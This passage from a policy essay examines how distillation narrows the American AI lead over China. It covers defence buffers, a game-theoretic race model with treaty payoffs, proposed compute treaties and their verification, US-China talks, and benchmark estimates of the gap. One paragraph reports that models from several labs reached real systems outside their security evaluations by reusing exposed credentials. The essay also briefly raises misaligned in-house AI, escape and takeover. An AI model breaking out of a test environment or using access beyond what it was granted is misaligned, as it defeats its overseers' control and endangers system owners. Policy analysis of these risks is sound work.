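Some threats may have no affordable defence. A society would have to protect millions of people from an engineered disease that an attacker would need to release only once. Toner accepts that the necessary changes may be too hard or the buffer too short, and that several new dangers could arrive together.

Bernardi and colleagues' framework offers a partial answer, because defenders can interrupt an attack at more than one stage. DNA screening could stop some attackers from getting the material, early detection could contain an outbreak, and masks work against many airborne pathogens, including new ones. None of these has to work perfectly to save lives. But if even the best combination would leave a risk of catastrophe, preparation can't replace delaying the capability's spread, and a biological threat needs a much longer buffer than a software flaw does.

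Patching may also be too slow. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. A patch is one such clue because it shows which lines of code were wrong, so publishing it may endanger people who don't update at once.

Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, is more hopeful. Quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, he argues that a program contains a finite number of defects and that defenders can finally find them all. Developers can also scan new code before release, so that flaws never reach users. This is a good reason to expect well-run software to become safer in the long run, though old equipment that nobody updates may never become safe. The argument is less reassuring for the next year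 or two, and Mozilla's engineers say they haven't yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs.

An adaptation buffer is the time a capability takes to spread from the frontier to everyone else. Its most serious limitation is that it wouldn't help against a misaligned system built by the leader itself, which would be dangerous inside the company from its first day. Lawfare makes this point about model release rules, which don't address what companies do with AI internally. Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument and is much less optimistic that adaptation would work against it.

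Defences would still help. During security evaluations last summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Ordinary security would have stopped many of these intrusions, and it would also hinder the kind of swarm Amodei fears. Bernardi and colleagues also suggest audits, whistleblower protection and human approval for high-stakes decisions. An AI company could apply these to its own systems. Against an AI far better at hacking than any defender, these defences might gain a little time at most. A government that takes this danger seriously needs alignment research, and perhaps treaties or a mutual slowdown, as well as better defences.

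### What leakage does to a buffer

Preparing defences still depends on some lead, because a careful developer has to see the capability before careless or hostile users get it. If Mythos Preview had first appeared as a free download, Mozilla and its attackers would have started using it to search Firefox for bugs on the same day. Good forecasts would have given Mozilla some warning, but it could not have begun that search without the model.

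Suppose that defenders can foresee a capability three months before the first model has it, and that a freely available model matches it nine months after the first model does. Defenders then have twelve months to prepare. If distillation brings the free model forward by four months, they have eight. A country that needed a nine-month lead to achieve dominance would have lost its chance, because its lead would be only five months, but defenders would still have two-thirds of their time and every repair they had already made.

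Leakage would do the most harm to the slowest organisations because it takes months off the end of the buffer. Large technology companies patch early in that period, whereas water companies and volunteer projects, which Glasswing served last, are still catching up near the end.

Attackers can also get around a buffer without distillation. The illegal resellers described by the NCSC gave them direct access to commercial models, so they didn't have to wait for someone to build a copy. Withholding the most dangerous model from the public prevents much of this resale. But Anthropic can vet 200 partners far more thoroughly than the hundreds of thousands of defenders it expects to need help, so widening access brings the same risk of leaks as enlarging a coalition of democracies.

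Anthropic could reduce that risk by giving most defenders finished patches instead of access to the model. A patch may show an attacker where one flaw was, but it is much less useful for training a rival's model than months of access would be.

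## The case for agreement over racing

Better defences can't protect anyone from a misaligned AI inside the company that built it. More time for safety work might, but a leader that is losing its lead through leakage has little time to spare. It could get more time by agreeing with its rival that both will slow down.

The argument for such an agreement builds on Bostrom's point that developers in a close race can be less cautious. If rivals keep learning from a leader's models, the leader has to hurry to stay in front, and hurrying makes an accident more likely. This makes racing less attractive, while a limit on both sides offers as much safety as before.

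### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this problem into mathematical form. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under four rules:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
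4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

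Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth that much to it. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s*. Overtaking pays if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which means if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses

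*s* = Δ/*e*,

or complete safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity. The leader always wins, but the follower's distance determines how careful it can be.

### What a smaller gap does

With an enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the race has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster. The follower might then distil the leader's models and halve the gap to 0.2. If the leader stayed at 0.5, the follower could overtake with a safety level just under 0.3. That would be worth about 0.3 to the follower, compared with 0.1 for letting the leader win. The leader would therefore cut its safety level to 0.25. It would still win, but the leakage would have raised everyone's risk of disaster from 50 to 75 percent.

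Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements only briefly, but we can use their payoffs to value one. If both teams promise complete safety and the leader gives up its head start, each team is equally likely to build the AI and has an expected payoff of (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6.

| Gap | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Value of racing to the leader | Value of racing to the follower | Value of the treaty to each |
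|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 25 percent | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50 percent | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 75 percent | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.6 |

The leader would rather race when the gap is 0.6 but would rather sign the treaty when the gap is 0.4, even though signing means losing its lead. The follower always prefers the treaty.

These figures assume that both sides keep their word. A leader with a gap of 0.4 should sign only if the chance that the treaty fails and ends in disaster is below about 17 percent. With a gap of 0.2, that limit rises to 58 percent. A government with a short lead therefore has reason to accept inspections that a government with a long lead would reject as too weak.

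Less enmity also makes the race safer. With a gap of 0.2, halving the enmity to 0.4 brings the leader's safety back up to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

The model is crude, and its percentages are not forecasts. In it, capabilities never change during the race, and the first AI decides everything. A leader also can't pause for alignment research and then resume, although the plans for using a lead depend on doing so. If Ding is right that AI will change the balance of power over decades, finishing first matters less and both sides can be more cautious.

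### Information and the number of competitors

Distillation could narrow the gaps between all the teams, which in the model is like lowering μ. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, the average chance of disaster is *e*/μ − *e*²/(3μ²), as long as μ is at least as large as the enmity *e*. With an enmity of 0.8, halving μ from 2 to 1 raises that chance from 35 to 59 percent. Open-weight copies may also create more competitors, which would raise it further. With five teams instead of two, and μ still at 1, the chance rises from 59 to 79 percent.

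Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about capabilities can also raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 0.8 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 38 percent if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. It rises to 63 percent if each team knows only its own, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. If both teams know both capabilities, it is 59 percent.

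This matters for treaties because inspections would show each side how close the other is. In that example, moving from private to shared knowledge makes a race a little safer. With μ = 2, the same change raises the chance of disaster from 27 to 35 percent. So if a treaty collapsed after years of inspections, the race that followed could be more dangerous than if there had been no inspections. But secrecy makes it harder to build trust, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, and neither government is likely to accept limits that it can't check.

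### Whether a lead helps or hinders agreement

Anthropic argues that a large American lead would make Beijing more willing to negotiate over safety, and that a close race would make companies careless. The model supports the claim about carelessness, at least when both sides can see the gap.

Ding disagrees, and in ChinAI he quotes Armstrong and colleagues' finding that extra teams can sometimes reduce the danger. That finding is about the number of teams when each knows only its own capability, not about the size of the leader's advantage, so it doesn't support him.

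His other argument is better. He thinks tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, which in the model means raising enmity. Suppose controls widen the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raise enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader's safety then falls from 0.5 to 0.375, so whether a lead makes the race safer depends partly on how the leader got it.

The AI Futures Project's argument starts from how short the lead is. Lifland thinks only an international slowdown is likely to provide enough time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. They expect that if the United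 States and China both stopped but everyone else continued, the next competitor would catch up within a couple of years.

Supporters of agreement accept part of Anthropic's reasoning about Beijing. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of *AI 2040*, describes the treaty it recommends, Plan A, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He reports that the AI Futures Project finds it plausible that China would agree, partly because China is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

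But Washington would also have to sign an agreement, and a lead makes that less likely. In September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government that had just gained a two-year lead would be under even less pressure to give it up. Anthropic's plan would improve America's bargaining position but give it less reason to make concessions.

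Leakage also affects when each side wants to negotiate. A leader that expects its advantage to shrink should trade it early, while it is still worth something, but a follower that expects to catch up anyway should wait. A deal is most likely if Washington doesn't expect to pull away and Beijing doesn't expect to overtake it. Distillation and chip controls may together produce roughly that situation.

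### Limits on training and research

Scher and colleagues want to stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Their proposed treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The ban would cover runs as large as some already completed, such as the one for DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

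A fixed limit on computation gets weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, a step they describe as regrettable but necessary.

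Plan A would let AI progress continue under a ceiling. In Alexander's summary, the United States and China raise the ceiling together, and companies still train and sell models below it. In the mid-2030s, both countries stop at AI about as capable as the most gifted people and use it to work on alignment. The agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 in the scenario, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

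The two plans differ partly because Plan A doesn't count on a treaty lasting. Alexander cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026, and recalls that the Iran nuclear deal barely survived two years. A halt lasting decades would have to outlive several governments on each side. However, Plan A accepts more powerful AI before anyone has solved alignment. It relies on guarded data centres to keep these systems from escaping. Lifland would accept either plan.

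Even people who want a treaty disagree about where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Only four specify thresholds, and their bans start anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range. A critic of the AI Futures Project objects that Plan A explains in detail how to make compute visible but has no procedure for making decisions. That gap is serious because the plan's ceiling can move. If American companies say their next models are safe and Chinese inspectors disagree, somebody has to decide whether to raise it.

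### How each side could check

Neither government would trust the other's claims, so both plans rely on counting AI chips, which come from only a few factories. Under Plan A, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them to data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

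Scher and colleagues propose banning anyone from keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 NVIDIA H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. Both governments would also use their own intelligence services and encourage whistleblowers.

Cheating would be easier if a country could train one model across many hidden sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres, and argues that a government could easily afford a 30 percent increase in cost. With the 16-chip limit, the same project would need 6,250 sites, which would be far harder to hide and run. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests also capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a competent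 government might disguise the transfers.

Research is harder to inspect than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. But a new algorithm can exist in one researcher's notebook, and an inspector may learn of it only when someone uses it.

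Some of the equipment also doesn't exist yet. Alexander writes that the monitoring technology in Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot system, on a rack of NVIDIA H200s, that taps the network and repeats computations to check what the chips have been doing. Amodo sells hardware engineering, so it has a commercial interest in this work. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

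Export controls complicate this work, and Ding warns that they could be especially damaging if governments come to rely on monitoring built into chips. China would have to allow that monitoring, and American designs would cover less of its computing power as it switched to its own chips. The switch may already be under way. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November China had placed few orders for the H200, which it can buy under licence, while it tries to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

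### Copying during a pause

A pause doesn't stop distillation if companies keep selling their existing models, and training limits would restrict only some distillation. Training takes roughly six operations (FLOP) per weight for each token. Suppose a Chinese developer has a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time, and trains it on 6.4 billion copied tokens, the number Epoch AI estimated for R1's worked examples. That takes about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half the amount that would require approval under Scher and colleagues' treaty.

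The treaty would restrict larger distillation campaigns, though small, targeted copying would still escape its controls. It also bans further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP, which this developer would reach at about 170 billion tokens. The exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba for May to July may have contained more than a trillion tokens. Inspectors would also check that monitored runs used only approved methods, and the treaty could exclude unauthorised distillation from those methods.

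An agreement could require each government to punish its own companies for unauthorised distillation. This would keep the American lead roughly as it was when both sides stopped, so China would have little reason to sign. Alternatively, an agreement could let both sides copy freely up to a common ceiling. China would gradually catch up, but it would learn little from American models about how to exceed the ceiling, because those models would stop there too. Plan A comes close to this, since it makes the permitted models available to everyone.

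Free copying looks like the better basis for a deal. It gives China something valuable in return for accepting inspections, and it spares the two governments from policing millions of conversations. Washington would have to give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. The deal would also have to cap AI at a level that both countries, and probably many others, could safely have.

Providers would still need to check who their customers were. A hidden project could train on answers from permitted models and save its few unmonitored chips for other work, which could shorten the decade that Plan A depends on. Companies in countries outside the treaty could also copy those models and then continue past the ceiling.

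### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have begun to discuss AI risks but have not agreed to slow down. They decided to hold a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former officials thought such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. That insight would be useful even if the talks never led to a treaty.

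By September, US and Chinese negotiators were considering a way to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, listed mistrust among the obstacles and noted the accusations of AI theft between the two countries. Leakage may therefore strengthen the case for an agreement while making negotiators trust each other less.

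When they met in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi approved the alert channel and established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described a summit without major breakthroughs. In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. Two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

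Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Trump named superintelligence, his administration's term for AI in general, as an area for more cooperation. But he also told APEC leaders that he opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

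Bessent announced one specific result, an agreement between the leaders that AI should never take major military action without human involvement. Compliance would be hard to verify. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, considers some AI agreements workable but expects severe political difficulties in regulating mobile AI devices such as weapons, because governments don't want rivals inspecting these devices. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but Xinhua's account contains nothing so specific.

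The two governments' positions broadly fit the race model, in which the follower always wants a treaty and the leader may not. Xi asked for coordination, while Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But Xi's statement is weak evidence that China would accept inspections, because a country that is behind gains from any limit on the leader and gives up nothing by calling for human control. A better test would be whether Beijing accepts a proposal for a small reciprocal inspection, such as one data centre in each country.

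Scher and colleagues recommend starting with confidence-building and transparency, and adding limits in stages. An alert channel and shared testing methods could be that first step. But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the new restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal to strain relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

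## How long the American lead is and how much leakage has shortened it

A government deciding whether to race, negotiate or build defences needs to know how far ahead it is. Published estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from about six weeks to eight months, and some newspapers put the gap at only 3 percent. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. On the broadest public index, the best Chinese model was four to eight months behind in the spring and summer of 2026. Nobody has shown how much longer the lead would be without distillation.

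### Seven months on average

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. Epoch estimates how difficult each benchmark is, then finds the capability score that best fits a model's results. A plain average would be misleading because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have been tested on all of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

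Using data up to December 2025, Epoch found that every frontier model since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months. It measured the gap each day as the time since the best American model had scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

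Epoch then compared open-weight models with closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. This is nearly a comparison of China with the United States, because the best open-weight models of that period were Chinese and the best closed ones were American. But Epoch used a more generous rule this time, so the result doesn't show that China had gained three months. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model's original score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

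### Kimi K3 and the size of each jump

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and was by far the largest open-weight model when it was released. In Moonshot's own tests, it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. The blogger scaling01 (2026) objected in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the 35 benchmarks included no tests of cybersecurity, biology or work with very long texts, and little serious mathematics.

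In Epoch's data from 1 September, K3 scores 157.3, between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2, released on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6, released on 5 March). So K3 came out 4.4 to 5.3 months after American models of about the same ability. scaling01 had found the same range in July from a preliminary score.

Applying this method to other dates shows how quickly the answer can change:

| Date in 2026 | Best Chinese model (ECI) | American frontier models just below and just above it | Lag in months |
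|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 (151.0) | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025; Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 to 6.4 |
| 15 July | Qwen3.7-Max (153.6) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025; GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 7.1 to 7.9 |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 (157.3) | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026; GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| 1 September | Kimi K3 (157.3) | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026; GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 5.9 to 6.8 |

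The measured lead shrank by more than two months overnight when Moonshot released K3, and by September it had grown back by a month and a half. Moonshot had been working on K3 for some time, but outsiders could only measure it once it was public. The gap therefore looks shortest on the day of a strong Chinese release and then grows by a day every day until the next one. An American official who read the index on 15 July might have thought a six-month pause was safe, and would have been wrong by the next morning.

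### Converting points into months

SCSP gave a more recent comparison in October, with Claude Fable 5 at 163 points and K3 at 158. To turn the five-point gap into months, we need to know how fast the frontier moves. Epoch found that it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason step by step came out. That gives

5 ÷ 14 × 12 = 4.3 months.

Epoch's comparison of open-weight and closed models seems to offer another rate, because it reported an average gap of 8 points as well as an average lag of four months. If 8 points equal four months, then the gap is

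5 ÷ 8 × 4 = 2.5 months.

The first answer is better. Eight points in four months is 24 points a year, and the frontier has not moved nearly that fast. Epoch compared the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The four-month figure is low because the rule for catching up is generous. Under the stricter rule, 8 points correspond to six months, or 16 points a year, and SCSP's gap becomes 3.8 months.

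The conversion depends on Epoch's scale staying the same, and the two reference models score 130 and 150 in both the December 2025 and September 2026 data. Individual scores still shift as new test results come in. Between July and October, K3 went from a preliminary 155.5 to 157.3 and then 158, while Fable 5 went from about 160 to 162.5 and then 163. Both rose by similar amounts, so the gap stayed between 4.5 and 5.2 points.

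Epoch's scores are imprecise, with 90 percent intervals of 154.7 to 159.7 for K3 and 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the gap could be from about one to nine points, or one to eight months. The range is probably narrower, because the models were scored on many of the same tests and a flaw in one test can affect both scores. Still, the index is not precise enough to support a plan that works with a five-month lead but fails with a three-month lead.

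### Tests the developers had not seen

A developer can train its models for well-known benchmarks, so a high score may partly reflect that training. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and that its figures may therefore understate the gap.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used some tests of this kind on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested two months. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five subjects, including two that DeepSeek shouldn't have seen. Here are the results for six of them, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for comparison:

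| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (not public) | Moving programs to another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 32% (estimated) |

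The two software tests make the most useful comparison. GPT-5.5 does about equally well on both, but DeepSeek V4 falls from 74 percent on the well-known SWE-Bench Verified to 44 percent on the private PortBench. DeepSeek V4 may have had more practice at the kind of work in SWE-Bench, or it may be particularly weak at moving programs between languages. Either way, it looks much closer to GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified than on PortBench.

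To combine the nine results, CAISI gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + *e*^(δ − θ)), which is one half when capability and difficulty are equal. On CAISI's reporting scale, each additional 200 points of capability triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12.5 times DeepSeek V4's. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

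CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls, so it isn't disinterested. But it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one benchmark to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI's conclusion is also supported by Epoch's index, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2, just below GPT-5, which was eight and a half months older.

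CAISI called DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but V4 may not have been the most capable one in China. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier, and Kimi scored almost two points higher on Epoch's index. CAISI's figure of eight months is therefore compatible with the five or six months for April in the table of Chinese models.

### Kimi K3's hacking ability

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested K3 a week after its release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of attack. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. K3 scored 32.2 percent and the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US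 rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The American models reached the test's highest level, running any code the attacker likes on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 reached it on none.

The second test is a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which a model has to break into and cross in 32 steps. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight hacking model in June, reached step 11.

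The institutes didn't convert these results into months, and K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone. But K3 is clearly much weaker at hacking than a five-point gap on a general index would suggest. For anyone relying on the lead to protect infrastructure, this test matters more than the general index.

An attacker choosing between public models may find K3 more useful than its average scores imply. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and a criminal can try more than once. Its safeguards also didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. However, the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

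### Why the percentages are so small

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported that the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March 2026 and that the gap had "effectively closed". *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, cites that figure and a newer one from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, down from 9 percent in May. Its June figure was 6 percent, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

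A small percentage can still mean a lag of several months. SCSP's scores of 163 and 158 also differ by only 3 percent, but that gap represents more than four months of progress. The percentage means little on that index because Epoch could have set its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, which would have made the same five-point gap 8 percent.

A different weakness of percentages based on test scores is that they depend on the test. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 is level with GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics, 6 percent behind on the science questions and 44 percent behind on PortBench. Easy tests pull the average gap towards zero because both models get nearly everything right. Bloomberg Intelligence's series suggests that Chinese models gained ground during 2026 on whatever it measures, but a government can't work out from its 3 percent figure how long it could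 pause without losing the lead.

Estimates in months also depend on the test. scaling01 put K3 only 1.5 months behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, against about five months on the ECI. Short programming jobs and office-style tasks that a model carries out by itself make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, which scaling01 fairly regards as a measure of everyday usefulness. A company in Brazil or Indonesia choosing a cheap model cares mostly about everyday usefulness, so the smaller gap matters more for a coalition of democracies that hopes to win customers. The larger gap is a better guide for anyone worried about new scientific or military abilities.

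Whether the American lead is shrinking depends on the index. If July's trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027. On the ECI they would never catch up, because the American frontier was rising at least as fast.

Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China used to be two to three years behind and is now two to three months behind. Epoch's data don't support so large a change, because the largest gap they show since 2023 is 14 months. A gap of two to three months fits only the indexes most favorable to Chinese models.

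### Unreleased models and the latest figures

These comparisons count a model from its public release, but a company can use it earlier. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before Project Glasswing began. Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates to be about as capable, reached the public on 9 June. Measuring from public releases therefore dates this level of ability three and a half months after Anthropic first had it. scaling01 also thinks that American companies test their models for safety more thoroughly, which could hide another month of their lead. Chinese companies hold models back too, but the little that outsiders know about Mythos suggests that counting from internal use would lengthen the American lead.

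All the lags so far measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. For a government planning a pause, the time China will need to reach today's American level matters more. scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its limited release. If Moonshot or Zhipu kept up its own recent pace, it would match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, less than nine months after that release. These forecasts assume steady progress, and a single large model such as K3 can make them wrong. They are longer than the backward-looking lag of about five months because they start from a model that the public couldn't use and assume that Chinese companies will improve more slowly than the American frontier did.

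The most recent figures conflict. Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 percent gap was the smallest it had recorded, but Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, warned on 27 November that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind. SCSP's October comparison is somewhat dated because it uses models released in June and July. Epoch's trend line, extended to the start of December, puts the American frontier near 169, so a Chinese model would have to score about 164, well above K3, to keep the gap at five points.

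### How much of the closeness comes from leakage

Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. People close to Chinese developers call it one factor among several, and the history of the gap gives their view some support. According to SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch's index, the gap shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then widened to 9 by November 2025.

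Most of the narrowing therefore came before the huge campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. US agencies say that Chinese companies were already extracting outputs in late 2024, and earlier copying probably went undetected, so distillation may have helped from the start. But to be the main cause, it would have to explain most of a 23-point gain made largely before the period for which there is good evidence of massive copying. Distillation is a more plausible explanation for the fall from 9 points to 5 by July 2026, because the largest known campaigns took place that spring and summer. Moonshot's decision to build a much larger model could also explain that fall.

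The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other things. CNAS explains why such patterns can't establish whether distillation is responsible. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, which may be the easiest skills to copy, but these skills also sell, and a company short of chips would concentrate on them even if it copied nothing. CNAS thinks distillation helps a great deal, partly because competent companies in a fierce market would hardly put so much effort into something useless. That is a good reason to believe that copying is worth the effort, but we can't tell from it whether copying saves a company two weeks or six months.

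In the clean test that CNAS describes, a developer trains the same model with and without the copied data. The version without it should get the best replacement data the developer could produce itself, since a company that lost access to Claude would do the same. Both versions would also have to be trained from scratch. If they were built on an older model that had learned from Claude, both would benefit and the test would miss the effect. If the version with copied data scored 157 on the ECI and the other scored 154, copying would have added three points, or about 2.6 months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

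Outsiders can't run this test at full size, but they could run it on small open models of several sizes, copying from a stronger model with its owner's permission. Washington's claim would look doubtful for a model as large as K3 if the benefit of copying shrank steadily as the models grew, and much easier to believe if the benefit held steady or grew.

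## Which parts of a national lead leak through outputs

A lead in AI includes the best models and everything used to build them: chips, electricity, training software, unpublished methods, and staff who remember which experiments failed. A rival that buys a model's answers can learn some of this within weeks and some of it not at all.

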